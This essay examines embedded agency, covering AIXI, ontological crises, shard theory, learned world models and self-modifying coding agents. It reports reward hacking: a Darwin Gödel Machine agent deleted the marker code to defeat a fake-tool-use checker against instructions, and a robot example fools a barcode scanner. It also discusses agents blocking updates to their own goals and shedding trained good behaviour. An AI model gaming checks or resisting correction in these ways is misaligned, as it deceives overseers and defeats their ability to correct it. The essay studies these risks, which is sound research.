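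Replacing probabilities with logical proofs can make matters worse. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that looks for proofs about what each note would yield and takes the five if it finds a proof that the five yields more. Because of Löb's theorem, the agent, given enough time, finds a proof that taking the ten would yield nothing, so it takes the five. The statement it proved is true only because, in logic, any statement that begins "if the agent takes the ten" is true when the agent doesn't take it.

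A planner outside its world avoids this problem because its action is a free input to the world, like a button press in a video game. *Embedded Agency* leaves open what "the result of an action I will not take" should mean for an embedded agent. Faster hardware would not settle this question, because the theory is incomplete.

### Computability

AIXI is more powerful than any of the computable environments it considers, so it is never among its own hypotheses. Those hypotheses also don't include a warehouse with AIXI in the cabinet, unless an ordinary program can reproduce AIXI's behaviour there.

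*Embedded Agency* points out that AIXI's predictions stay close to those of the best computable predictor in any world, computable or not, and that includes such a warehouse. But AIXI loses the guarantee about its actions there.

Restricting the planner to simpler hypotheses doesn't automatically solve the problem. As the commenter who raised the chess-player example points out, searching a whole class of runnable strategies and following the best one usually takes more resources than any strategy in the class. Suppose the robot considers every program of up to 20 bits and allows each one a second to run. There are about 2.1 million such programs, so trying them all could take 24 days, and the robot's own method is not one of the one-second programs it considers. The commenter notes that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, likewise needs more computing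 time than the strategies it learns from.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem also limits any planner that runs on a computer. It implies that no computable set of probabilities can agree with every consequence of a sufficiently rich theory, such as arithmetic, so the planner's beliefs must conflict with some consequences it hasn't yet proved. The planner could correct its beliefs each time it finds a new proof, but according to *Embedded Agency* they may then swing wildly instead of settling down.

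AIXI is uncomputable, but not every planner is. Given enough time, a program can plan perfectly well in a small world with known rules. AIXI's hypotheses also don't include AIXI itself, but theorists have proposed modified versions that can reason about agents like themselves, though these still assume unlimited computing power.

### Damage to the cabinet

Suppose a loose shelf hangs above the robot's cabinet. If the robot takes boxes from that shelf, it can sort 10 boxes by noon, but there is a 0.3 probability that the shelf will fall and destroy the cabinet after the robot has sorted 2. If the robot leaves the shelf alone, it will sort 9. The risky plan yields an average of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6 boxes, so the robot should leave the shelf alone.

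An ignorant planner assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions, so it misses the danger. It may correctly predict that the shelf will fall and dent a steel cabinet, but it still expects 10 boxes and takes the risk. *Embedded Agency* compares AIXI's model of the world to an environment with a slot for the agent. AIXI can represent almost anything happening around the slot, but not something else taking its place there.

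Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a better model could still make this mistake. It might correctly predict that its program will change but ignore the change when it calculates the value of its actions. A designer therefore has to include the cabinet in the robot's model of the world and make sure the robot uses that part of the model when it plans.

AIXI can partly get around this problem. The environments it considers could include a warehouse where its commands have no effect after the shelf falls, which would give roughly the right value for a crushed cabinet. But the robot can't learn this from its own experience, because the first accident would destroy its program. It might learn by watching shelves fall on other robots' cabinets, but only if it knew that the cabinet against the wall held its own program. *Embedded Agency* describes a proposal to provide this knowledge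 through a "bridging hypothesis", which connects what an agent knows about itself from the inside with its description of the physical world.

This vulnerability comes from a mistaken assumption, which a designer can remove by treating the cabinet as one more object in the warehouse. The robot must then predict what its own program will do after a knock, but it has too little memory to do so in full detail.

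### Goals and training signals

Larsen's longer note raises another difficulty, which is how an embedded agent could acquire a goal over trajectories. Let S be the set of world states and Sⁿ the set of trajectories n states long. A goal over trajectories is a function Sⁿ → [0,1], which scores a whole trajectory from 0 to 1. When people train a program to play chess, their scoring rule can have this form because the rule can take the complete game as input. The program might then learn an internal goal of the same form, for instance by learning to recognize winning positions.

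Outside a game, no scoring rule can take as input the position of every atom at every future moment. It uses only some observable quantities, which Larsen calls L, so its form is L → [0,1]. He concludes that it makes no sense to ask for the agent's goal to equal the scoring rule, because they are functions of different things. The agent couldn't store a complete function over trajectories either, so it would have to represent its values in some other way, and Larsen doesn't know how. Similarly, the LessWrong post *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework* argues that "gap", a common word for the difference between a training objective and a learned one, wrongly suggests two comparable things that a clever idea could bring closer together, when they are different kinds of function.

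Suppose the warehouse trains its robot with a scanner that counts the barcodes on each shelf. On one trajectory, the robot puts all fifty boxes on the correct shelves. On another, it peels off the labels, sticks them to the shelves and leaves the boxes in a heap. The scanner counts fifty both times, so any rule that uses only the count gives both trajectories the same score.

The scanner's count doesn't contain enough information to separate good trajectories from bad ones, so changing the form of its rule is not enough. Scoring each trajectory by the count it would produce turns the rule into a function over trajectories, which is exactly the form Larsen asks for, but this function still gives the maximum score for peeling labels.

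Larsen considers a bridge that would supply the missing information:

$$R(\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim M(\ell)}\,[\,O(m)\,]$$

Here ℓ is the observations given to the scoring rule, and M is a model of the world that assigns probabilities to whole trajectories based on those observations. O is the intended goal, which scores each trajectory m, and R is the average of those scores, weighted by the probabilities from M. If M assigns a probability of 0.9 to honest sorting and 0.1 to label-peeling after a count of fifty, and O scores them 1 and 0, the robot receives R = 0.9.

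Larsen holds that nobody can compute R this way. This is literally true for any world of realistic size, because M would have to assign probabilities to complete histories of a world that contains M. A program could estimate the average by sampling from a coarse model, but the training would then be only as good as that model. For example, a capable robot might find a new way to fool the scanner that the model misclassifies as honest sorting.

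A commenter in the thread raises this worry more generally. They first point out that many trajectories fit the same observations, so M has to return probabilities, a correction that Larsen adopted. They then object that the bridge seems to lose embeddedness, because nobody yet has a theory of how an agent inside the world can know about that world. Such a theory would also have to hold up when a powerful optimizer was searching for its mistakes. The commenter also questions why anyone would build a system whose safety depended on getting this right.

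Hibbard tries to build such a bridge by defining utility functions over a learned model of the world. The designer can't know in advance what the model will contain, so they write a description of, say, a box on its correct shelf, and the agent looks for matching objects in its model. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard acknowledges that errors in the model then become errors in the goal. He wants the agent to recalculate its utility function as its model improves.

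This remedy conflicts with stability. Suppose the robot's early model treats empty cartons as boxes, and the robot expects a later update to exclude them. By its current utility function, it will score higher if it prevents the update and keeps shelving empty cartons. Hibbard recognizes that an agent might remove the updates for this reason.

### When the terms of a goal disappear

A better model may also lack the things that the goal refers to. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is an agent's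 inventory of what exists.

AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to the reward it perceives, and its perceptions keep the same form even when its beliefs about the world change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the world, and the reward is only a proxy for it, just as the barcode count is a proxy for the number of sorted boxes.

He proposes translating the goal instead. U scores the states of the old model, and a map φ (phi) converts each state of the new model into probabilities over old states. The agent can then score a new state by averaging U over those probabilities. To find φ, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other as accurately as possible. Each model should predict nearly the same movements and sensor readings when the agent translates into the other model and back.

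De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old inner positions. The translated goal was still to stand at the right end, as most people would expect.

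The same map gives a more doubtful result for other goals. If the original goal had been to stand in the third position from the left, the translation would give full utility to the *fourth* position in the longer corridor and about half to the third. In the old corridor, "third from the left" and "second from the right" were the same place, and the translation matches "second from the right". A designer who had put a charging point at the third position would want "third from the left". The map uses only the structure of the two models, which doesn't show which description the designer meant.

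De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally practical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. Better algorithms might reduce the computation required, but they wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the old goal doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

People seem to survive such changes fairly well. *Embedded Agency* suggests that this is because everything people value belongs to high-level descriptions of the world, so a new theory of particles doesn't change their values. One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* proposes that an agent could keep the model in which its values were first defined and add new models alongside it. That works as long as the old model fits the agent's observations. In de Blanc's corridor, it stops fitting after three steps from the left end, when the old model predicts that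 the agent is at the right end and its sensors show that it isn't.

An agent in this position can't decide whether a successor shares its goal until it has chosen how to translate that goal into the successor's model. If the agent wanted the third of four positions, and two successors with the five-position model aim for the third and fourth positions, either successor could have kept the agent's goal, depending on the translation.

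## Evolution and machine learning give general agents inside the world

A trajectory planner needs a model of its world that includes itself, and a goal stated in the model's terms. Larsen's second design, local search, starts with neither and keeps small changes that improve the score. Evolution produced people in roughly this way, and people are both general and embedded. But the procedure doesn't test what the resulting agent would do if it could rewrite itself.

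### Variation, scoring and retention

Suppose the warehouse robot's program contains 1,000 adjustable numbers that determine how the robot responds to its sensor readings. An engineer writes a separate search program that changes one number slightly, lets the robot work for a morning, and counts the boxes on the correct shelves at noon. If the count is higher than before the change, the search program keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old number and tries another.

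The warehouse determines what each change leads to, and the search uses only the count. It doesn't interpret any of the numbers or predict what the robot will do, so it avoids the paradoxes that face an agent predicting itself.

The search can even deal with the loose shelf above the robot's cabinet, a danger that a single robot can't learn about from its own accidents. If the engineer runs a hundred robots in a hundred warehouses, those that disturb the shelf will deliver fewer boxes, and the search will copy the others.

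Evolution varies designs through mutation and recombination, scores them by how many offspring survive, and retains them through inheritance. Machine learning mostly uses a more efficient version called gradient descent. A neural network is a program with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent calculates for all the weights at once whether raising or lowering each one would improve the score, then moves each weight slightly in that direction. This calculation uses the network's formulas but doesn't require a description of the network's goals.

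Improving a design in small steps can take much less work than trying every possible design. Suppose a design has 20 switches, and each correct setting adds one box to the daily count regardless of the other switches. Trying every combination would take 1,048,576 mornings, while scoring the starting design and then flipping one switch at a time would take only 21.

This saving depends on the switches being independent. If a wider gripper and a stronger motor each lose a box on their own but together add ten, a search that makes one change at a time and accepts only improvements will never fit both. It will be stuck at a local optimum, a design that no single change improves.

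The existence of humans shows that local search can get past such obstacles and produce a general embedded agent. It doesn't show that local search usually succeeds, because nobody would exist to observe the result if evolution had failed. It also doesn't show that local search needs little time or few trials, since evolution took billions of years and ran trials in parallel across the whole planet.

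### The world model inside a general agent

The search works without a model of the world, but the agent it finds may contain one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that agents that are general in a particular sense must contain such a model. For those agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

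The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the charging point, then grip a box", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

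The theorem also assumes that the agent is competent. For every goal up to some maximum depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ (delta) is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate of the environment's probabilities, with an error of at most:

$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,(1 - P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

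Here P is the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and P̂ is the estimate. Suppose the robot's gripper holds on half of all attempts, the robot can handle goals 101 sub-goals deep, and δ is 0.1. The formula gives √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so an observer who knew only the robot's policy could place the gripper's success rate between about 0.425 and 0.575. To make the error ten times smaller, the robot would have to handle goals about a hundred times as deep.

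The proof extracts this information by giving the agent either-or goals. For example, someone could ask the robot either to make more than k successful grips in a hundred attempts or to make at most k, and to show by its first action which goal it has chosen. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. If it switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 50, the gripper must hold about half the time. This method requires only that the robot be competent, not that it state this probability or follow any axioms of rational choice.

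The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be optimal for goals about the next state without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. With more training, the agents could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The error shrank even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption about competence.

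This theorem proves more than the Conant–Ashby theorem, under which a policy that takes the same action in every state can count as a "model". But this theorem shows only that the information is present in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state and to less general agents.

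Richens and colleagues' agent is dualistic because its program is not part of the state it observes, so their theorem is only suggestive for a robot whose program is stored in a cabinet. To reliably achieve goals involving that cabinet, the robot would probably have to know the effects of rearranging the memory cards inside. A search for general agents may therefore also produce agents that know enough to rewrite themselves deliberately.

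### High scores and unwanted habits

Local search selects behaviour that scored well, and many goals can lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a green lamp marks the correct shelf for each box on all 500 training mornings. A robot that aims for correct shelves and a robot that aims for green lamps will shelve the same number of boxes correctly every morning, so the search won't favour either. If the warehouse owner later moves the lamps, the second robot will skilfully put boxes on the wrong shelves.

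*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency*, a forum essay that describes itself as highly speculative, predicts the same for any agent that learns an inner goal, which researchers call a mesa-objective. Training would favour a goal that merely correlated with a good score. Larsen's argument about types gives another reason to expect a mismatch outside games.

The lamp-seeking robot could be stable despite the mismatch, because it might keep its goal through every rewrite. Larsen worries that a trained system may have no single goal to keep. He thinks machine-learning models contain only patterns of behaviour that led to good scores in training.

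Larsen finds such a pattern in himself. When something sugary is in front of him, he eats it. He doesn't endorse this on reflection, and would try to remove the pattern if he were redesigning himself. An AI system that could modify itself might likewise try to remove its own patterns, including many that made it look well behaved in training. Larsen considers this the main obstacle to combining all three properties.

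*Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes how an agent might come to rewrite its habits. A program that plays platform games starts with fixed reactions, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If jump height varies between levels, the program learns to adjust its reactions. If the levels combine many such changes, so that jumping sometimes also fires a shot and there are fragile vases nearby, the program can't memorize an adjustment for every combination. It then has to judge new adjustments against some goal.

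Testing adjustments during play is risky, so the program begins to test them in an internal model, and later uses that model to plan. At first, its old reactions mostly override its plans. But planning works better than the reactions in unfamiliar situations, and it leads the program into more of them, so training gives planning more and more weight. Eventually the planner can rewrite most of the reactions, and the program becomes a unified maximizer.

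If this story is right, the agent's instability is temporary. The final maximizer would have Omohundro's reason to protect its goal. But a designer who had tested and approved the agent's earlier reactions could not be sure that they would survive the planner's rise. The essay offers no experimental evidence and warns that its details are certainly wrong. It describes a way that reflection could undo training but does not estimate how likely that is.

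### Drives that protect themselves

Shard theory offers the strongest case against Larsen's conclusion. It describes values as many separate drives, called shards, that learning builds and particular contexts activate. Quintin Pope, one of its leading researchers, told the podcast AXRP that values affect both which plans come to mind and which plans people prefer when comparing them. Someone thinking about how to get their mother out of a burning building pictures firefighters rescuing her, and probably not an explosion throwing her body clear, although that would also get her out.

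According to shard theory, such drives can be stable without a utility function. A drive for paperclips makes an agent less likely to choose any plan that leads to fewer paperclips, including a plan to delete the drive. This applies Omohundro's argument to each drive separately and implies that an agent made of learned drives would preserve them by default.

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a shortcut through a staff walkway if it logs the usual route instead. The shortcut gets +5 from the robot's drive for speed, −3 from its caution because the robot might hit someone, and −3 from its honesty because the log would be false. The robot takes the shortcut only if the total is positive.

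| Drives present | Speed | Caution | Honesty | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | +5 | −3 | −3 | −1 | Refuses |
| Caution removed | +5 | none | −3 | +2 | Accepts |

Now suppose the robot considers a rewrite that would remove its caution, and the only effect would be to make it take this shortcut. If every drive scores the rewrite by that effect, the total is again 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, so the robot keeps its caution, as shard theory predicts.

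But under shard theory, contexts activate drives. The robot's caution may respond only to people in a walkway, and there are none inside the cabinet. If caution stays inactive while the robot considers the rewrite, the total is 5 − 3 = +2, and the robot deletes its caution. The argument for self-protection therefore works only for drives that respond to a rewrite's distant effects as well as to their usual triggers. For example, a sugar craving triggered by a biscuit may not influence a plan to change one's diet next month.

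A commenter in Larsen's thread accepts that some patterns would disappear but asks why those would be the ones that matter. They argue that people tend to dislike rarely rewarded drives, such as the drive for sugar, because these have little influence and interfere with other drives. Most people, they say, don't want to remove their altruism and don't conclude on reflection that death is good. They consider teenage nihilism as a counterexample but note that it usually ends quickly. They also suspect that more intelligent people are slightly more altruistic, though another participant reports being told that intelligence and compassion are unrelated in people.

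A reply in defence of Larsen's view suggests that good behaviour may depend on a balance among drives, so removing some could disrupt it even if nobody can predict which will go. It adds that the drives that plan ahead, seek power and protect themselves may come to dominate, and that these are probably less kind than the rest. The writer calls both points too "handwavy" to deserve much credence.

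The robot example shows that the point about balance is stronger than its writer suggests. Removing caution makes the robot start to falsify its log, even though its honesty is unchanged. How often this would happen depends on how close the drives' totals are to zero. If honesty had scored the shortcut −9 instead of −3, the total without caution would be 5 − 9 = −4, and the robot would still refuse. But a designer has little reason to expect training to produce such a margin, because a search that scores only behaviour gives the same score to a refusal at −1 and a refusal at −7.

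According to Pope, people want to go on being good but don't mind whether they stay better at programming in Python than in JavaScript. He attributes the difference partly to feedback from other people about which preferences to have. Another difficulty, then, is that an AI system that learned without comparable feedback might preserve different traits than people would.

Participants in the thread also consider what else might keep people's values steady, such as constant reward signals or direct experience of their own feelings. If one factor were mainly responsible, designers could warn an AI system that changing it would change the system's values. The system might then avoid the change without being reflectively stable, much as someone who doesn't trust themselves with biscuits might not buy any. If many factors mattered, designers would be unlikely to think of every warning. The participants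 could reason only from people, but experiments have begun to measure how language models revise their values.

### What human evolution is evidence for

Evolution is the best-known example of a search that produced agents with goals other than the one it selected for. It selected people's ancestors by how many descendants they left, yet people use contraception, and few treat the number of their descendants as the purpose of their lives. Gradient descent is also a local search guided by a score, so some researchers expect trained AI systems to develop goals that differ from their training objective, and to act on those goals when circumstances change. *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* relies on this similarity, because its account is meant to apply to both evolution and gradient descent.

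Pope compares training a neural network to a brain's learning within one lifetime. In his account, the genome specifies the brain's structure at birth but stores little information about behaviour, so its role resembles an engineer's choice of a network's starting weights. The brain then learns mostly by predicting its sensory input, guided by rewards. A language model similarly learns mostly by predicting text, followed by a little reinforcement learning (training by reward).

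The sizes of the genome and the brain support part of this comparison. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or roughly 750 megabytes in total. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing just one bit for each would take about 12,500 gigabytes, so the genome cannot list them individually, though it can still build in a liking for sweetness. Gradient descent, in contrast, adjusts the weights of the finished network directly. On this view, people's indifference to their number of descendants is weak evidence about what gradient descent will produce.

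But Pope doesn't think that training gives a system its training objective as a goal. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 to reduce prediction error, but he argues that this is not GPT-4's goal, if it has goals at all. Both sides therefore expect learned goals to differ from training objectives, but they disagree about whether the difference is a reason for alarm.

Pope thinks the best way to give an AI system human values is to copy the process by which people acquire them. He compares this to copying a painting by hand. A photograph would match the colours more exactly, but a second painting might reproduce the texture and smell of the original, even if the copyist did not know they were important. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, objected that a camera gives much finer control over the things someone can measure.

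The choice between these analogies matters less for stability than for predicting which goals a system will learn. A liking for sweetness is inborn, but people learn within their lifetimes to reach for a particular biscuit tin. Larsen's example of a pattern that someone would remove therefore still applies under Pope's comparison, as does the commenter's example of altruism, which people also partly learn and mostly want to keep.

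Neither analogy involves an agent that can freely edit its own mind. People can't delete a craving by deciding to, so we haven't observed what they would remove if they could, or what they would be like after ten revisions.

### Searching over an agent's own code

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a working local search in which AI agents change their own code. It is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that changes its program only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

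Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives it tools and instructions. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent analyses logs of its own test results, and the system turns this analysis into a proposed new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its code, which creates a new agent.
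4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems in existing software projects, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The archive helped the search escape local optima. Two versions on the way to the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than the ones before them, and a search that accepted only improvements would have abandoned that line. The gains also carried over when Zhang and colleagues swapped the underlying language model for a newer one. With the newer model, the original agent solved 19% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

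The agents could change only part of the system. Zhang and colleagues held constant the language model's weights, the benchmark, the rules for maintaining the archive and the method of choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that the procedure for generating improvement instructions was also fixed, and they built a successor that can edit it.

| Part of the system | Darwin Gödel Machine | *Hyperagents* version |
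|---|---|---|
| Agent's tools and working methods | Editable | Editable |
| Procedure that proposes improvements | Fixed | Editable |
| Language model's weights | Fixed | Fixed |
| Tests and scoring | Fixed | Fixed |
| Choice of parents | Fixed | Fixed in the main experiments |

The extra freedom made the search more general. The original system had a median score of zero at predicting which research papers a conference would accept. The successor scored 0.71 without anyone adapting it by hand. The starting agent had scored zero because it failed to give answers in the required format, so part of the gain came from learning to do that.

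Neither system shows that an agent able to change its goal will keep it. Each system keeps optimizing for test scores because the tests are outside the code that its agents can edit, and the search keeps sampling agents that do well on them. An agent that valued something else but scored equally well would be just as likely to become a parent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, guides its search by how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs. This comes closer to evaluating what kind of descendants an agent builds, but it measures their performance, not their goals.

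Fixed tests can also fail to keep the search on its intended goal. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a language model from writing fake records of tools it had never used. Their code put special markers in the records of real tool use, and a checker that the agents could not access counted any markers in the model's own text as evidence of faking. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by honest means. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The fake records continued, but the checker could no longer detect them.

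## Fixed reactive systems are stable and embedded but not general

A sponge, Larsen's example of a stable and embedded system, is a fixed reactive system. Its body determines in advance how it responds to its surroundings, and it doesn't plan or rewrite itself. By contrast, one agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine defeated a test by editing code that the test relied on.

Sponges have no nerves or muscles. Cells inside them beat tiny whip-like hairs that draw water in through pores and push it out through a larger opening, and the sponge takes bacteria and other food from the water as it passes. Many sponges slow or stop pumping when sediment gets in. An old-fashioned thermostat is even simpler. It contains a strip of two metals that shrink by different amounts as the room cools, so the strip bends until it touches a contact and switches the heating on. As the room warms, the strip bends back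 and breaks the circuit.

The warehouse robot could work the same way if an engineer replaced its program with a table. The table would list one of the four actions for each of the roughly one million possible sensor readings. The robot would take a reading, find its row, perform the action listed there and repeat.

These systems are easy to embed because they do none of the things that cause trouble for an embedded planner. A thermostat has no model of the house that would have to include itself. The table robot never predicts its own next action or has to value an action it won't take. A falling box can still destroy the memory cards that hold the table, but the design doesn't depend on this being impossible. An engineer who has thought of the loose shelf can even fill in the rows so that the robot keeps away from it.

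### Stability without a choice

Yudkowsky's definition of reflective stability concerns an agent that can choose its successor. A sponge produces successors, as buds and larvae, but their design comes from its genes and any mutations. Some deep-sea sponges descended from filter feeders now catch small crustaceans instead, and this change happened without any sponge approving or rejecting it.

"Stable" can therefore mean two things. A system is stable *by incapacity* if it cannot change the property, as with the sponge and the thermostat. It is stable *by refusal* if it could change the property but declines because of the consequences. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent does this when it turns down the staple program because it expects the program to lead to fewer boxes.

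Taken literally, the definition covers the sponge. "Whenever it has a choice, it approves only filter feeders" is true of an animal that never has a choice, just as "every unicorn in the warehouse is white" is true of a warehouse with no unicorns. But "whenever it has a choice, it approves only hunters of crustaceans" is also true of the sponge. Because the sponge satisfies the definition for both properties, we can't use the definition to learn which one it would keep.

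The table robot is a borderline case, because its gripper can open the cabinet that holds its table. If the row for the reading at the cabinet door contains "turn", the robot turns away every time and the table stays unchanged. If the row contained "grip", the robot would start to open the door. Neither row depends on what a new program would do. If someone left two programs inside the cabinet, one that sorted boxes faster and one that made staples, the robot with "turn" would ignore both. A realistic planner would install the faster sorting program and refuse the staple-making one. The table robot's stability is much closer to the sponge's than to the planner's. It is also fragile, because a new camera that produced a different reading at the door would make the robot use a different row.

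If only refusal counts as stability, Larsen's sponge is embedded but not stable, and his claim has examples for only two of the three pairs. A small device could supply the missing example. Before installing a new table, it compares each row with the current table and rejects the new one if any row differs. The device can install other tables but refuses to, and it fits inside a steel cabinet.

But the device also rejects every correction and every added row, so it can never become more general. An engineer could relax the rule to accept any table that sorts boxes at least as well. The device would then have to predict the results of using each table in the warehouse, which is the problem that the embedded planner couldn't solve. Refusing changes is an easy way to preserve a property that a machine can check by inspection, such as being an exact copy, but it is harder to preserve a goal this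 way.

### How large the table would have to be

With four actions to choose from, each row of the robot's table takes 2 bits. A million or so rows then take 256 KiB (a KiB, or kibibyte, is 1,024 bytes), which any modern chip can hold. This table uses only the latest reading, however, and a robot facing an empty shelf may need to know whether it has just put a box down or has just arrived. Its engineer could add rows for the last two readings together, or the last three:

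| Readings used | Bits | Rows | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latest | 20 | about 1 million | 256 KiB |
| The last two | 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 256 GiB |
| The last three | 60 | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 256 PiB |

A laptop could store the table for two readings, but the table for three would fill more than 14,000 hard disks of 20 terabytes each. The table for fourteen readings would have about 2 × 10^84 rows, more than the usual estimate of 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. If the robot takes one reading a second, fourteen readings give it fourteen seconds of memory. Better sensors also enlarge the table, since each additional bit doubles it.

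A table with a row for every possible history could be arbitrarily general, because its author could fill each row with the action an ideal planner would choose there. It would also be stable, because it would never change. But it would be too large for any object inside the world to hold, so, like the trajectory planner, it is stable and general but not embedded. The number of action sequences the planner has to compare grows similarly fast, but this adds to its running time instead of its memory use.

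### The debate over universal plans

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued over whether a robot could manage with reactions prepared in advance. A classical planner works out a sequence of actions from a known starting situation to a goal, so one unexpected event can ruin the plan. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, gave the planner a goal but no starting situation, so it had to work out a suitable reaction to each situation it anticipated, including sabotage. The robot would carry all these reactions, together called a universal plan, and use whichever matched its current situation.

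The computer scientist Matthew Ginsberg thought such plans would be far too big. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, ignored the cost of working out the reactions and considered only the electronic circuit needed to store them. Suppose the robot has n yes-or-no sensors and a output wires. The circuit has g gates, each of which combines two signals in one of 16 possible ways. Then there are

$$(2^a)^{2^n} \ \text{universal plans, but at most}\ \ 16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+a} \ \text{circuits.}$$

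The left side is the number of ways to assign outputs to all 2^n readings. On the right, each gate has one of 16 types, and the 2g + a gate inputs and output wires each connect to one of g + n signals. When there are fewer circuits than plans, some plans have no circuit with g gates.

For the warehouse robot, n is 20 and a is 2, since two wires can encode four actions. That gives 2^2,097,152 plans. There are at most about 2^1,761,000 circuits of 50,000 gates, so they can carry out fewer than one plan in 2^336,000. Nearly all plans need roughly 59,000 gates or more, and with 40 sensors they need about 30 billion. Ginsberg gives a higher number, on the order of 2^n, but the growth is exponential either way. Using a rougher plan doesn't help much, because a circuit that decides only *whether* to act still has to distinguish 2^n readings.

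Ginsberg doubted that real tasks were among the rare exceptions with small circuits. He used Schoppers's own example, in which a baby keeps knocking over the blocks that a robot is stacking. Ginsberg wrote that if the baby kept moving the first block, the best choice would depend on many details, such as whose baby it was, and he might carry both blocks at once or lock the baby in the bathroom.

He accepted that a designer could prepare a robot for all the reasonably likely events. If something else happens, a robot prepared only for those events must either make a new plan or remain limited by what its designer foresaw. A robot limited in this way lacks generality in the sense that matters for Larsen's claim.

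Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that Ginsberg had counted arbitrary functions, but useful ones are not arbitrary. The same count would show that vision is impossible, because there are exponentially many possible pictures with n pixels. Most of the warehouse robot's 2^2,097,152 plans are gibberish. In a sensible plan, the robot might grip whenever one sensor bit indicates a box within reach and another indicates an empty gripper. A single gate can detect that combination and replace 262,144 rows. Neural networks also exploit such regularities, which helps explain how Larsen could put the trained systems of 2022 beside a sponge, though newer systems may not belong there.

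Chapman had a working program to support his reply. Ginsberg had offered the problem of stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which allows more than 9!, or 362,880, situations. Chapman's program, Blockhead, copies any stack of lettered blocks that it is shown. It consists of a circuit of 152 gates and a visual system that can place a handful of markers on the scene. Blockhead works as follows:

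1. It marks the bottom block of the stack it has to copy.
2. It finds another block with the same letter and moves anything on top of that block to the table.
3. It puts the block on the new stack.
4. It moves the first marker up one block and repeats the process until there are no more blocks to copy.

Chapman ran Blockhead on a problem with 45 blocks, which allow about 10^56 arrangements, and it acts correctly in every one. It doesn't need a separate reaction for each arrangement because most differences between them don't matter. For example, if another block is on top of the one Blockhead needs, the right reaction is to put that block on the table, whichever block it is.

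Ginsberg had dismissed an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson because it relied on sensors made for the problem, including one that detected how much of the word was finished. That criticism applies less to Blockhead, since operations such as moving a marker to the next object on the right would be useful in many tasks. Blockhead has an easier job than a real robot, because its visual system reads the blocks from the simulation's data instead of recognizing them in an image. It also remembers where its markers are, so it isn't purely a table that maps sensor readings to actions. Chapman insists for this reason that Pengi, a similar program he and Phil Agre wrote to play a video game, is not "reactive". The circuit that selects actions is still fixed in both programs.

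Blockhead shows that a fixed system doesn't need a separate entry for every situation. It is still far from general, because all 10^56 situations belong to one task. If its owner wanted the blocks sorted by colour, Blockhead would keep copying stacks. Chapman acknowledges similar limits in Pengi, which is specific to its game, doesn't improve with practice and can't cope with some kinds of novelty. He suggests that learning new skills from practice might fix all three. A program that learned this way would no longer be fixed, and its designer would have to consider what else the learning might change.

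Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, defends universal plans on different grounds, presenting them as a store of precomputed answers that uses more memory so that the robot can respond sooner. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguishes plans that give an action for every situation from stores that cover only some. A robot with a partial store needs a planner for the remaining situations, which brings back the difficulties of embeddedness.

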